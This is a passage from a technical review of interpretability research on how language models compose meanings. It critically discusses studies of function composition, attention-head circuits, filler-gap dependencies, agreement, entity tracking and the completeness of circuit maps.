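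Accuracy differed little between the two patterns. The strength of the intermediate result explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks, and the intermediate result also appeared in many examples that the model got wrong.

### What predicts a direct solution

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that a model skips the intermediate step when a task corresponds to a simple shift between its input and output vectors. They tested this by looking for a single vector t for each task such that:

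output vector of g(f(x)) ≈ input vector of x + t

They fitted t on 100 examples and measured the cosine similarity between predicted and actual output vectors on the rest. Tasks with a better fit showed a weaker trace of an intermediate result. This relationship accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks, and for 61–75% in four other models. The researchers suggest that after training, some combined functions are represented well enough that the model can treat them as single steps, and that the model composes the others.

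The idea is plausible, but the fit may partly measure how similar a task's answers are. Khandelwal and Pavlick represented each answer by its first token. Llama 3 encodes each number up to 999 as a single token, so 1935 probably starts with "193", and about a dozen such tokens would cover most film directors' birth years. If these tokens have similar output vectors, one value of t could land close to all of them without using any information about the film. Comparing the fit with one for shuffled answers would show whether this happens. There are also only 12 tasks, three of which are the same antonym task in different languages.

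The relationship was weaker, at 30%, when they instead read the vectors by inserting them into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token.

### Whether the model uses the intermediate result

The logit lens, like a probe, can find information that the model doesn't use. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore patched vectors between tasks that share their first step. For example, the Spanish prompt might contain "bogus", whose antonym is "authentic", and the German prompt "philosophical", whose antonym is "practical". They would take the vector from the German run where "practical" is most visible and insert it into the Spanish run at layer 18, about two thirds of the way through the model. If the vector holds only the antonym, the Spanish run should produce the Spanish word for "practical".

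The results partly matched this prediction. On average, the score of the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95. The score of the new antonym's Spanish translation rose by 0.20, but that of its German translation rose by 0.24. These scores must be reciprocal ranks and not probabilities, because the score of the original antonym's German translation also fell, by 0.40, and two probabilities cannot fall by more than 1 in total. The patched vector evidently contained something about the antonym that the model could use, along with either the finished German answer or an instruction to translate into German. The patch was much better at removing the old answer than at producing the new one.

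The evidence was weaker in other tasks. The effects were smaller for questions about a product's company. Patching from "add 10 and double" into "add 100 and double" mainly transferred the first task's final answer, so the vector may not have contained the intermediate sum.

### Shared intermediate states that the logit lens misses

A model may compute an intermediate result rather than solve a task directly, even when the logit lens does not detect that result. Chang and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃) and found that inputs with the same intermediate result formed tight clusters in the models, yet the result could not be identified with the logit lens. Training never required the models to output this result, so its internal form was not tied to a vocabulary token.

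When the researchers used the same lookup table for both steps and added 2,500 training examples of the first step alone, they could read the intermediate result at the second token with the logit lens from layer 3 onwards. They credit the added examples, but sharing one table may also have helped, since the model then looks up intermediate results in the same table as inputs. Some of Khandelwal and Pavlick's "direct" solutions could likewise contain an intermediate state in a form that matches no token.

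Chang and colleagues used causal tracing to check that the clusters mattered. They replaced x₁ and x₂ with a pair that had a different intermediate result, then copied single vectors from the run on the new pair into the original run. Copying vectors at the second token in the lower layers strongly affected the answer, so that position held much of the information about the pair that the model still needed.

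Tracing alone can't show that the vector held the intermediate result, because a vector that stored x₁ and x₂ separately would have the same effect. The clustering makes separate storage less likely. A stricter test would patch in the vector from a different pair with the same intermediate result, which should leave the answer unchanged if the vector holds only that result.

Whether a shared state formed depended on the training data. The only evidence in that data that two pairs have the same intermediate result is that they give the same output when combined with the same third token. Test inputs with more such evidence formed tighter clusters, and the model learned to answer them sooner. Without any such evidence, accuracy stayed at about 2%, which is chance for 50 possible answers.

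The number of examples needed for near-perfect accuracy on new combinations grew with roughly the 2.26th power of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary required almost five times as many examples. The exponent stayed about the same for models with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

A model can also succeed without a shared state. In the version of the task where x₂ affects the output along two paths, a model with only context-dependent versions of the intermediate result reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data. Similarly, if "book" can affect a sentence's meaning both through "book thieves" and on its own, as global compositionality allows, a model may not need to build one context-free vector for the phrase.

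### A circuit for applying a newly defined function

These experiments identify layers and positions but not the components that perform the composition. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) traced the attention heads in a small transformer trained on a colour puzzle. The model has a two-layer encoder, which reads the whole prompt in both directions, and a two-layer decoder, which writes the answer.

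Every prompt defines its own symbols and functions. A simple one could contain:

- **Question:** B S A
- **Colours:** A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- **Function:** A S D = pink red

The function S gives the colour of the third symbol, then the colour of the first. A is red and B is blue, so the answer to "B S A" is "red blue". The model got 98% of 2,000 new puzzles right.

Tang and colleagues describe its method as matching two sets of position labels:

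1. In the colour list, an encoder head at "A" attends to the "A" in the question and copies its position, third. At "B" it copies "first".
2. A second head passes these labels from the symbols to their colours, so "red" now carries "third" and "blue" carries "first".
3. In the function's definition, one head links "pink" to its symbol, D, and another links it to the function's name, S. Comparing the positions of D and S shows that "pink" comes from the third symbol.
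4. When the decoder is about to write its first colour, one of its heads attends to the first colour in the definition, "pink", and picks up the label "third".
5. The output head looks for the colour that carries "third" from the question. It finds "red" and writes it. The decoder then repeats the last two steps for the next colour.

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which changes only what one component sends to another. Ordinary patching changes a component's output everywhere. The researchers ran the model normally and stored its activity. They then replaced one head's output with its average over many inputs, while holding everything else that fed the target head at its stored values. The change in the target head showed how much it depended on that connection.

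Some heads showed up in only one version of the test. The researchers could find heads that were sufficient alone by keeping a single source head and averaging out the rest. But the two heads in the third step each supply half of the information, so the researchers had to remove heads one at a time to find them.

To check the account, they swapped the position codes of A and B where the first head reads them, and left the rest of the circuit alone. If the output head selects colours by position label, its attention should shift from "red" to "blue", and it did. This shift is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, which general damage could also cause.

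However, the intervention did not fully control the words the model wrote, because most roles are shared by several heads. Two other decoder heads do the same job as the output head and partly take over from it after the third colour. The heads for the first, second and fourth steps also have backups, and one head contributes to both the second and third steps. The paper names eleven heads across all four layers. Each step is localised in a few heads, but the steps depend on one another, so the whole computation has to run through successive layers.

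The account is less complete on how the model chooses among definitions when a prompt contains several functions. In one example, the head in the fourth step attends to the first colour in each of three definitions at once.

### Abstract rules in the middle layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* that the middle layers of larger models turn information about particular words into abstract rules. They studied three Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

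Zhang and colleagues began by looking for pairs of attention heads with synergy, which means that two sources together give information that neither gives alone. For example, you need to see both of two coin tosses to know whether they match. The opposite is redundancy, where two sources give the same information, as two thermometers in the same room do. They recorded the size of each head's output at every generated token while the models solved ten maths problems, then calculated how much synergy and redundancy each pair of heads carried from one token to the next. Heads with high synergy were most common in the middle layers.

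*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) had already reported this pattern, and *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes it as holding across Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite.

Zhang and colleagues call their synergy measure a composition score, but it is only distantly related to semantic composition. It measures how much a head writes at each token but not what it writes, because it uses the size of the head's output and ignores the direction.

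Their test with word patterns is more relevant. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the rule ABBA, although they share no words. The researchers gave the models two complete examples of a rule and the first three words of a third. They trained a probe on one set of words to identify the rule from what each layer added to the residual stream, then tested it on another set. The probe did best in the middle layers, where the last visible word was also harder to recover.

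A high score does not necessarily mean that the model had worked out the whole rule. The six rules come in pairs with the same first three positions, such as ABBA and ABBB. A layer that represented only the pattern of the three visible words, ignoring the earlier examples, would narrow six options to two and allow 50% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. The word result is also limited because the probe examined only what each layer added to the residual stream, which could still contain the word's identity from earlier layers.

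### Removing middle layers and heads

Zhang and colleagues then skipped a layer, either throughout or only while the model processed the prompt. They also subtracted one layer's contribution from the input to a later layer, and measured the effect either at all tokens or only at later generated ones. In each case, they measured how much the later layer's contribution changed relative to its normal size. The middle layers generally had the largest effects. Skipping them only during the prompt still changed computation during the answer, so later tokens depend on these layers' earlier outputs.

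In a separate test, they removed attention heads cumulatively and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy fell fastest when they started with the high-synergy heads, more slowly with random heads, and most slowly with the high-redundancy heads. The paper plots these effects but doesn't give their sizes in numbers.

The comparison also confounds a head's synergy score with its depth. High-synergy heads are mostly in the middle layers, where removing any heads might do more harm than removing heads elsewhere. Random heads from the same layers would be a better control. The layer results need a similar check, since subtracting a large contribution would disturb later layers more than subtracting a small one, regardless of what the contribution contained.

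"Middle" is also a loose description. The high-synergy region starts early in Qwen3-4B, is broad in Qwen3-14B, and is wide and uneven in Gemma 3. In Llama 3.1, high-synergy and high-redundancy heads alternate across the intermediate layers. In all of these models, the outermost layers contribute less. This rules out composition spread evenly over all layers, but composition could still occur across most of them.

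### Steering by semantic operation

The maths problems and word patterns say little about meaning. Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, tested operations closer to ordinary language. They gave four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters a premise and a hypothesis, and the models had to decide whether the hypothesis followed, contradicted the premise, or did neither. For the premise "The company hired three new engineers last month", the hypothesis "The company hired new engineers" follows. The researchers then changed the hypothesis in one of six ways:

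| Operation | Changed part | New relation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "did not hire" | Contradiction |
| Antonym | "fired" | Contradiction |
| Quantifier | "no new engineers" | Contradiction |
| More general word | "new staff" | Neutral |
| More specific word | "new software engineers" | Neutral |
| Word of the same category | "new designers" | Neutral |

For each of 1,800 such changes, they took the vector at the prompt's last token after the change and subtracted the one from before it. A linear classifier identified the operation from this difference with 84.8–99% accuracy at the best layers. Three of the six operations always lead to a contradiction and the other three to a neutral relation, so the predicted relation alone would have narrowed the choice to three. Single words such as "not" and "no" would have helped further.

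Steering tests whether such differences affect the answer. The researchers averaged the differences for one operation to get a direction, then added a multiple of it to the residual stream while leaving the hypothesis unchanged. In three of the four models, this could switch the answer to the relation that the operation normally produces. It almost never did in Gemma 3 4B, even though that model had the most distinct internal pattern for each operation. An easily detected pattern may therefore still be hard to use to control the answer.

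A direction that switches the model's answer from "follows" to "contradiction" could simply make "contradiction" more likely, without the model negating the hypothesis. Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge this confound and ran checks within each relation, but they did not combine every operation with every relation.

They also applied each operation's direction (in this test, the main direction of variation in its differences) to examples written for the other operations. Most effects were small, which they interpret as little interference. But the unchanged hypotheses all follow from their premises, whichever operation they were written for, so a direction that really negated a hypothesis should also turn the antonym examples into contradictions. Among the three operations that produce contradictions, these cross-effects were at most 0.07 above a random direction. The averages include every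 layer and the unresponsive Gemma model, so they understate the effects at the best layers. Even so, the low transfer counts against the idea of general semantic operations as much as it supports the idea of separate ones.

The operations were most distinct between 59% and 97% of the way through the models. As in the definition task, this was measured at the final token, so it may reflect when information about the change reached that position rather than when the model processed the changed words.

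### From functions to phrases

Ordinary phrases differ from these tasks in what the model has to combine. Going from a palace to its country means recalling a fact, whereas "small elephant" requires the model to adjust one meaning in light of another. The colour puzzle requires no such adjustment either, since its circuit selects and copies colours, which is closer to binding words to roles. Chang and colleagues' first step, f₁(x₁, x₂), has the form of a two-word phrase, and the model combines the pair at the second token, as a left-to-right model must for "red car". But their lookup tables are random, so, as with an idiom, the result for each pair can't be predicted from its parts. The meaning of "red car" is much more predictable, so a model should need far less evidence to learn how to compose it.

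Nested phrases are a closer match. In "the capital of the country with the ruined palace", the outer phrase takes as its input the country that the inner phrase picks out. Khandelwal and Pavlick compare their test to localism, the property of working out smaller constituents before larger ones. Their results suggest that a model follows this order for some expressions but not others, perhaps because it has learned certain combinations as units, as it seems to do with names like "Star Wars".

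If so, phrases may form at different depths. A step-by-step solution needs the inner result before the outer one, so deeper nesting should push composition into later layers, while familiar combinations could form early. A mix of such phrases could explain the gradual decline in the pooling study's averages. Researchers could test this by varying nesting and familiarity separately and finding the layer at which patching the inner phrase's tokens stops affecting the answer.

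## Linking distant words: grammatical dependencies and entity tracking

In "which book did the student read", "which book" is the object of "read", but the verb comes four words later. Linguists call the displaced phrase "which book" the filler, and the empty place after "read", where an object would normally go, the gap. The tensor product studies use "filler" more broadly, for any word that occupies a position.

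A model has to recognise the filler, carry information about it to the verb, and use it there. Once attention has moved that information, patching should work at the later word rather than the earlier one, as with the subjects that Zhang and McCoy patched.

### From the filler to the verb

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, traced this route in Pythia-1B with pairs of prompts such as:

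- "The man knows **who** the teacher liked"
- "The man knows **that** the teacher liked"

The first sentence can end there because "who" is already the object of "liked", so a full stop is a likely next token. The second still needs an object, such as "her".

The researchers patched the residual stream, the attention and MLP outputs, and single heads, layer by layer and position by position. They scored each patch by the change in log odds, adapting a measure from Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*. Suppose that the "that" prompt gives "her" a probability of 0.20 and the full stop 0.05. After a patch from the "who" run, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.20. The score is:

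log((0.20 / 0.05) × (0.20 / 0.10)) = log 8 ≈ 2.1

A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and there is no upper limit. The effects had a clear order:

1. In the early layers, patching works at the filler, and the MLPs there contribute.
2. In the middle layers, a few attention heads carry the information to the verb. The main ones are heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9, counting from zero. The score for the residual stream at the verb rises sharply around layer 7, about halfway through the model.
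3. In the later layers, MLPs at the verb process the information further to produce the prediction.

Kumon and Yanaka plot the scores without listing them, so the order of the steps is clearer than their relative size. The same three heads stood out in 20 naturally occurring sentences.

The evidence is strongest for the heads. The verb is the same word in both prompts, so a head's output at the verb can differ only because of something earlier in the sentence. The evidence that early MLPs encode the filler's grammatical status is weaker. "Who" and "that" are different words, so the MLP outputs would differ even if the MLPs didn't encode grammatical status, as with the word pieces "lder" and "od". The researchers also inferred the links between the steps from the depth and position of the effects, without patching the connections between particular MLPs and heads.

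A further limitation, more important for semantic composition, is that the heads could carry only the fact that "liked" already has an object, not who or what the object is. That fact is enough to predict the full stop. Researchers could test whether the filler's meaning reaches the verb by swapping "which book" for "which letter" and measuring a continuation that depends on the noun.

### Which constructions share the route

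Kumon and Yanaka found the same pattern in seven constructions: two kinds of embedded question, direct questions, relative clauses, clefts ("It was the man that the boss scared"), pseudo-clefts ("Who the dancer is listening to is…") and topicalisation ("Actually, the kid the guest hated"). Prompts about capital cities gave a different pattern, although the linked words were a similar distance apart. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also used a shared mechanism, but the transfer happened in earlier layers.

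Words such as "any" and "ever", which linguists call negative polarity items, need a suitable context, such as a negative or a question. Across eight such contexts, the researchers found no single mechanism. When "no" began the sentence, for example, attention carried the information forward earlier than in other contexts. The researchers suggest that the model has to combine grammar with the meaning of the context, which varies from case to case. If so, composing meanings may be less uniform than linking a filler to its gap.

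Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, had already found sharing across the seven constructions in Pythia models. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction a and patches only the part of a vector that lies along it:

new vector = b + ((s − b) · a) a

Here b is the vector in the run being changed and s is its counterpart in the other run. Directions trained on some constructions also worked on others, but much less well on controls for subject-verb agreement and verb type. They worked better when the fillers in the two constructions were all people or all things. Because the researchers intervened on the residual stream, they couldn't tell which components had written the information to it.

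Trained directions can also overfit. Kumon and Yanaka found that distributed alignment search generalised poorly to new words and sentence templates, while ordinary patching gave consistent results. The same caution applies to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026), which used distributed alignment search on a small model trained on about 100 million words. It found signs of a mechanism shared between questions and topicalisation, but the mechanism depended on the particular words.

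Kumon and Yanaka also multiplied the outputs of the three heads they had identified by factors of up to 1.5. On BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, accuracy on filler-gap items mostly rose or stayed level. Several other categories also improved noticeably, including binding (which noun a word like "herself" refers to) and negative polarity items. The gains in subject-verb agreement all came from sentences with a phrase or clause between the subject and the verb, so the heads may help track sentence structure in general. Amplifying the corresponding heads in Gemma 3 1B slightly raised its accuracy on HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 52.3% to 54.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Amplifying other heads from the same layers would show whether these improvements are specific to the heads identified by patching.

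### When the wording blocks the link

"I know what she looked down and saw" sounds normal and "I know what he hates art and loves" sounds wrong, although both have a gap after the second of two joined verbs. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) tested 25 models on such sentences and found that how strongly the models predicted a gap correlated with human ratings, at between 0.54 and 0.80.

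Boguraev and Mahowald then applied interventions trained on simple questions to three small models. These interventions worked better on the joined verbs when the model predicted a gap more strongly. The models therefore seem to use the ordinary filler-gap mechanism here and to block it to varying degrees. Attention effects came before MLP effects, and from this order Boguraev and Mahowald infer that attention moves the information and MLPs process it.

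Information about whether a gap was possible affected GPT-2's output from the first verb onwards, but its effect in the other two models was weak until the last position. The models may be detecting whether the two verbs describe one connected event, which would require combining some meanings before the gap. The researchers could not rule out that the models rely on a simpler cue, since the first verb in the acceptable sentences often takes no object.

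### A circuit that changes after the model has learned the task

Arora and colleagues found that Pythia-1B learned its filler-gap mechanism in discrete stages. Kumon and Yanaka instead report that scores rose steadily. Scores on embedded questions were close to their final level by step 4,000 of 143,000, while scores on pseudo-clefts, which are much rarer, were still below theirs at step 10,000. But Kumon and Yanaka compared only six checkpoints, so they could have missed short stages.

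Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied a different dependency, subject-verb agreement, in more detail. The verb should be "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", so the model has to carry the subject's number past another noun.

They scored each component in two ways. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when they replace the component's output with its average. Sufficiency is how far the preference moves towards the other verb when they copy in the component's output from the paired prompt, compared with changing the subject itself. The table gives the lower of the two scores for each head in Pythia-1B. The second column estimates how many MLP neurons at the subject were needed for both scores to reach 50%.

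| Training step | Subject neurons | Layer 13, head 7 | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | At most 3.5% | 49.4% | 30.7% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 11.5% | 51.2% | 24.2% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 21.6% | 42.8% | 18.0% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 41.1% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 54.9% | 8.5% | 13.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 67.1% | 3.9% | 14.2% |

The model got 99.0% of the pairs right at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training, so accuracy did not improve as the circuit became much smaller and switched to a different main head. COMPASS also found changes in role circuits during training, but its measures were less reliable.

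In ten training runs of Pythia-410M, the circuits also generally became sparser, and the leading head changed in six of them. In two runs, the number of neurons rose again after a sudden setback in training. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, diffuse circuit helps the later one form, but they have not tested this.

They then built a circuit for the final Pythia-1B from 18 neurons and one head. On average, the log odds favoured the right verb by 3.48. Averaging out the circuit reduced this to 0.76, and copying the circuit from the paired prompt changed it to −2.29:

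necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 ≈ 0.78

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) ≈ 0.83

On 80 Wikipedia sentences, the figures were 73% and 82%. The circuit failed when an adverb such as "often" came just before the verb. It also leaves out some weaker routes and the MLP in layer 0, which may create the number information.

This is an extreme case of a computation that uses few components but spreads them across many layers. The circuit uses only 18 of the model's 131,072 MLP neurons. Ten act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12. The attention head in layer 13 then carries the subject's grammatical number to the end of the prompt, where the other eight neurons, in layers 14 and 15, adjust the verbs' scores. Interventions support all three stages, but the labels for individual neurons, such as "plural detector", come from observing when the neurons are active.

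Head 6 in layer 7 appears in both studies, although the main agreement head is not one of the three filler-gap heads. Head 6 ranks third for agreement at the end of training, with a score of 6.4%. This overlap fits the finding that amplifying the filler-gap heads also helped with agreement. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026) reports a broader overlap among kinds of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun, in seven models.

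### Where context settles who is meant

Grammar doesn't always determine which person a pronoun refers to. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul, but changing "successful" to "available" makes it refer to George. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, studied such pairs in ALBERT, an older model that reads a sentence in both directions. They masked the pronoun and compared the probabilities of the two names.

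They then swapped the vector at one token and layer between the two sentences. At the context word ("successful" or "available"), swaps in the early layers strongly changed the answer, but the effect began to fade around layer 9. Swaps began to have an effect at layer 6 for the masked pronoun, layer 7 for the rest of the sentence, and layer 9 for the two names. Information from the context word therefore seems to spread to other parts of the sentence before it reaches the names.

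Information took a more direct route when grammar was enough to identify the masked pronoun. In "They tried to call George but … weren't", the verb form alone identifies the pronoun, and the information mostly went straight from the verb to the mask. Swapping vectors between sentences with synonymous context words had no significant effect.

Yamakoshi and colleagues studied single attention heads by swapping the queries, keys and values separately. A head compares a query from one position with keys from other positions, then copies values mostly from those that match best. One head seemed to move information out of the context word, others brought it to the names, and in the last layer a head at the mask attended to one of the two names. Interventions support each of these effects, but the researchers inferred from the timing of the effects that they form a chain.

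ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so if a head acts at layer 8 but not at layer 3, it can only be because it receives different vectors there. This suggests that the head depends on earlier steps for its input. The results come from 58 of the 200 sentence pairs, those that the model got right both with the context word and with grammar alone. Some of the results may also reflect simple associations between a name or noun and the context word.

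### Swapping the contents of boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied links that change partway through a text. In a typical prompt, a rabbit is in Box R, a sock is in Box S and a toy is in Box T. After an instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R, the model has to name what Box R contains, which is now the sock.

When a model reads the swap instruction, it could update its record of all the boxes immediately, or keep the original record and apply the swap only when it answers. Oh and Demberg favour the second explanation. In patching experiments on Gemma 2 9B, information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the end of the prompt, while information about the boxes passed through the swap instruction and the question.

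They also found that patching the final colon had more effect than patching the full stop after the instruction. That comparison favours the colon, because any answer has to pass through it. Their better evidence is that patching the full stop affected the answer for only one box. If the full stop held a complete updated record, patching it should have affected all three.

They found the heads involved by working backwards from the answer with path patching, as Tang and colleagues did for the colour puzzle. They took the replacement values from a prompt with shuffled contents and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. Patching a receiving head's query tests whether the sending head influences where it attends, while patching its values tests whether the sending head supplies the information it copies. The table lists the groups of heads for Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers.

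| Group | Proposed role | Connection patched | Heads kept | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Retrieve the answer | To the answer's score | 11 | 21–40 |
| B | Find where the answer is | To A's queries | 17 | 11–32 |
| C | Update the position after the swap | To B's values | 9 | 0–22 |
| D | Pass on the swapped position | To C's queries | 1 | 17 |
| E | Supply the box's original identity | To D's values | 0 | – |

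With only these 38 of its 672 heads active and the rest averaged out, the model chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. But the right object's average lead over the alternatives, measured in the model's raw scores, fell from 8.87 to 2.76. Oh and Demberg don't report switching off one group of heads at a time in the full model, so it is unclear how much the model depends on each group.

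Group B has the best-tested role. The researchers took a prompt where the answer was in the first box mentioned and copied only B's attention pattern into the original prompt, where the answer was in the second. If B selects the position, the score of "rabbit", the first item, should rise. It rose by 6.79. In a control that changed the objects but not the position of the answer, the new object's score rose by only 0.26. The same test on group A raised the score of "rabbit" by 2.17, so A also seems to help select the position.

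The other labels are less certain. Oh and Demberg took the five roles from an earlier study as a guide to interpretation, and path patching tests whether a connection matters, not whether its label is right. The layers also don't fit the scheme perfectly. The single head in D is in layer 17, so it can't send anything to the three heads of C in layers 0, 8 and 16, which must contribute in some other way.

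Even so, the proposed chain must span several layers, because B uses C's result and A uses B's. A computation can therefore involve few heads and still extend through much of the network. But these heads mainly select and move information already in the prompt. Like the heads that link a filler to its verb, they don't show where a model combines two meanings into a new one.

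## How far a causal map of components can be trusted

Circuit studies show that changing certain components changes a model's answer. This means that composition happens in those components only if the map includes every component that could do the job, and if the components combine meanings rather than just copy a word to where it is needed. Most of the evidence that either condition can fail comes from grammar, arithmetic and artificial puzzles, but the methods are close to those used to find the semantic role circuits.

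### Redundant components

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, both carry the identity of the preposition to the end of "The courier delivered the package with the", and later layers need it from only one of them. With invented probabilities:

| Heads left on | Probability of "truck" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| B only | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing A has no effect, and neither does removing B, so a researcher who ablates one head at a time will call both irrelevant. Removing both destroys the answer. Yet each head passes a sufficiency test perfectly:

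faithfulness of A alone = (0.90 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 1

A researcher who happens to find A first could report a fully faithful circuit and never discover B.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. In an AND gate, the model needs both components. The direction of patching determines which kind a search finds. Putting corrupted values into a clean run, one at a time, reveals all the members of an AND gate but not all the members of an OR gate. Putting clean values into a corrupted run, one at a time, reveals all the members of an OR gate but not all the members of an AND gate.

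Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small in both directions. One task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The OR gates they found almost always joined heads to which earlier research had assigned the same function, as one would expect if the heads back each other up. Circuits from the two-way search were about as faithful as circuits of the same size from the usual one-way search, but removing the two-way circuits did more damage, so a high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

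Gradient methods can miss an OR gate entirely. Let a and b be the extent to which A and B are switched on, from 0 to 1, and let the output be a + b − ab. The gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero on the clean prompt because B is fully on. COMPASS is less likely to miss the gate because it averages gradients over five inputs. If both heads switch on in equal steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, the gradients are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The average of 0.4 gives both heads a substantial score, although the cut-off at 200 edges could still exclude one of them.

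### How many circuits are enough

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, looked for redundancy in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They multiplied the output of every attention head by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and trained only the gates:

1. They trained the gates to make the correct text as likely as possible, which gave a common starting point.
2. From there, they trained one copy with a slight pressure towards 1. If a gate still ends up near 0, its head interferes with the task.
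3. They trained another copy with a slight pressure towards 0. If a gate still stays near 1, its head helps with the task, or "facilitates" it.

A head is irrelevant if its gate simply follows the pressure. With g⁺ for the gate's value in the first copy and g⁻ for its value in the second, the scores are:

facilitation = g⁻

interference = 1 − g⁺

irrelevance = g⁺ × (1 − g⁻)

A head with g⁺ = 0.9 and g⁻ = 0.2 thus scores 0.2 for facilitation, 0.1 for interference and 0.72 for irrelevance.

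The researchers repeated this ten times for each model and task, with different random seeds. The table gives the percentage of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5, as a range over the four models.

| Task | In all ten runs | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Maths | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sparse circuits, each sufficient for the task. The syntax results fit this conclusion best. About a quarter of heads counted as facilitating overall. If each run had picked a quarter of the heads at random, about 95% of heads would have appeared at least once and practically none in all ten runs. The actual selection was more consistent than that, but still varied considerably between runs.

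Some of the variation may come from the training of the gates, since the gate for a head with a small effect could end up on either side of 0.5. A more direct test would switch off the heads that one run selected and check whether the heads from another run still suffice. The MLPs also stay on throughout, so each circuit is sufficient only in combination with them.

A head's function seems to depend on which other heads are active. In the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model, 72.8% of heads facilitated the syntax task in at least one run and 56.1% interfered with it in at least one. These figures add up to 128.9%, so at least 28.9% of heads must have done both, presumably mostly in different runs. A label such as "instrument detector" may be accurate only while certain other heads are active.

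The same study supports the use of activation patching. Heads that patching had identified in word-transformation and pattern tasks had significantly higher facilitation scores than other heads. Nam and colleagues describe patching as precise but not very sensitive, meaning that it rarely picks irrelevant heads but misses many relevant ones. They used each head's highest score from 10 or 20 runs, so the result shows that these heads belong to some sufficient circuit, which may not be the only one. If this carries over to semantic roles, the heads in the COMPASS circuits probably matter, but the circuits may leave out other relevant heads.

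### Several computations in one head

A map of heads and MLPs can also use the wrong unit. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the weight matrices of GPT-2 Small's heads and MLPs into simpler parts by singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A matrix that transforms a vector can be split into parts. Each part measures how far the input points along one direction, u, multiplies that by a fixed strength, σ, and writes the result along another direction, v. The researchers trained a mask over these parts to reproduce the model's output using as few as possible.

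They then examined head 6 in layer 9, which earlier work had identified as copying names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Three of its directions behaved differently:

- One separated names from actions. Names averaged +3.52, and words such as "went" and "gave" averaged −4.44.
- Another responded strongly to names, often more so at the first mention. "Kevin" scored 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second.
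- A third responded almost only to the first token of the text.

A map that lists this head as one component omits these differences. The same could be true of the layer 12 head that appears in all eight role circuits. It might carry the preposition along one direction and information about the verb along another. If so, its presence in every circuit would not show that the roles share a computation.

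The evidence for separate computations is weaker than the evidence for separate directions. Directions at right angles can respond to the same thing, just as the vector (1, 1) has equal components along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two of the three directions respond to names. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully established what each direction causes. Their best causal evidence comes from a pronoun task, where changing the strength of a direction reliably switched the model's prediction between "he" and "she".

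The masks also lose some of the model's behaviour. Removing 91% of the directions on the name task lowered accuracy from 79% to 70%. Removing 95% on a task about predicting a later year gave an exact-match score of 33%. Exact match is a harsh measure there because many years are acceptable answers, but the remaining directions clearly do not reproduce all of the model's behaviour.

Whole heads are more practical units than directions because they are part of the architecture, so different researchers can switch off exactly the same head. The directions depend on how someone chooses to split the matrix. It seems reasonable to study heads first and then directions within the important ones, as long as nobody assumes that each head has only one function.

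### Overlap without a shared function

The overlap between two circuits can overstate or understate how similarly they behave. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) trained a small model on ten operations on strings of symbols and found the neuron activations needed for each. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end overlapped by 36–42%, compared with 20–30% for most pairs. Yet the swap circuit got 27% of reversals right, while the reversal circuit got 96%.

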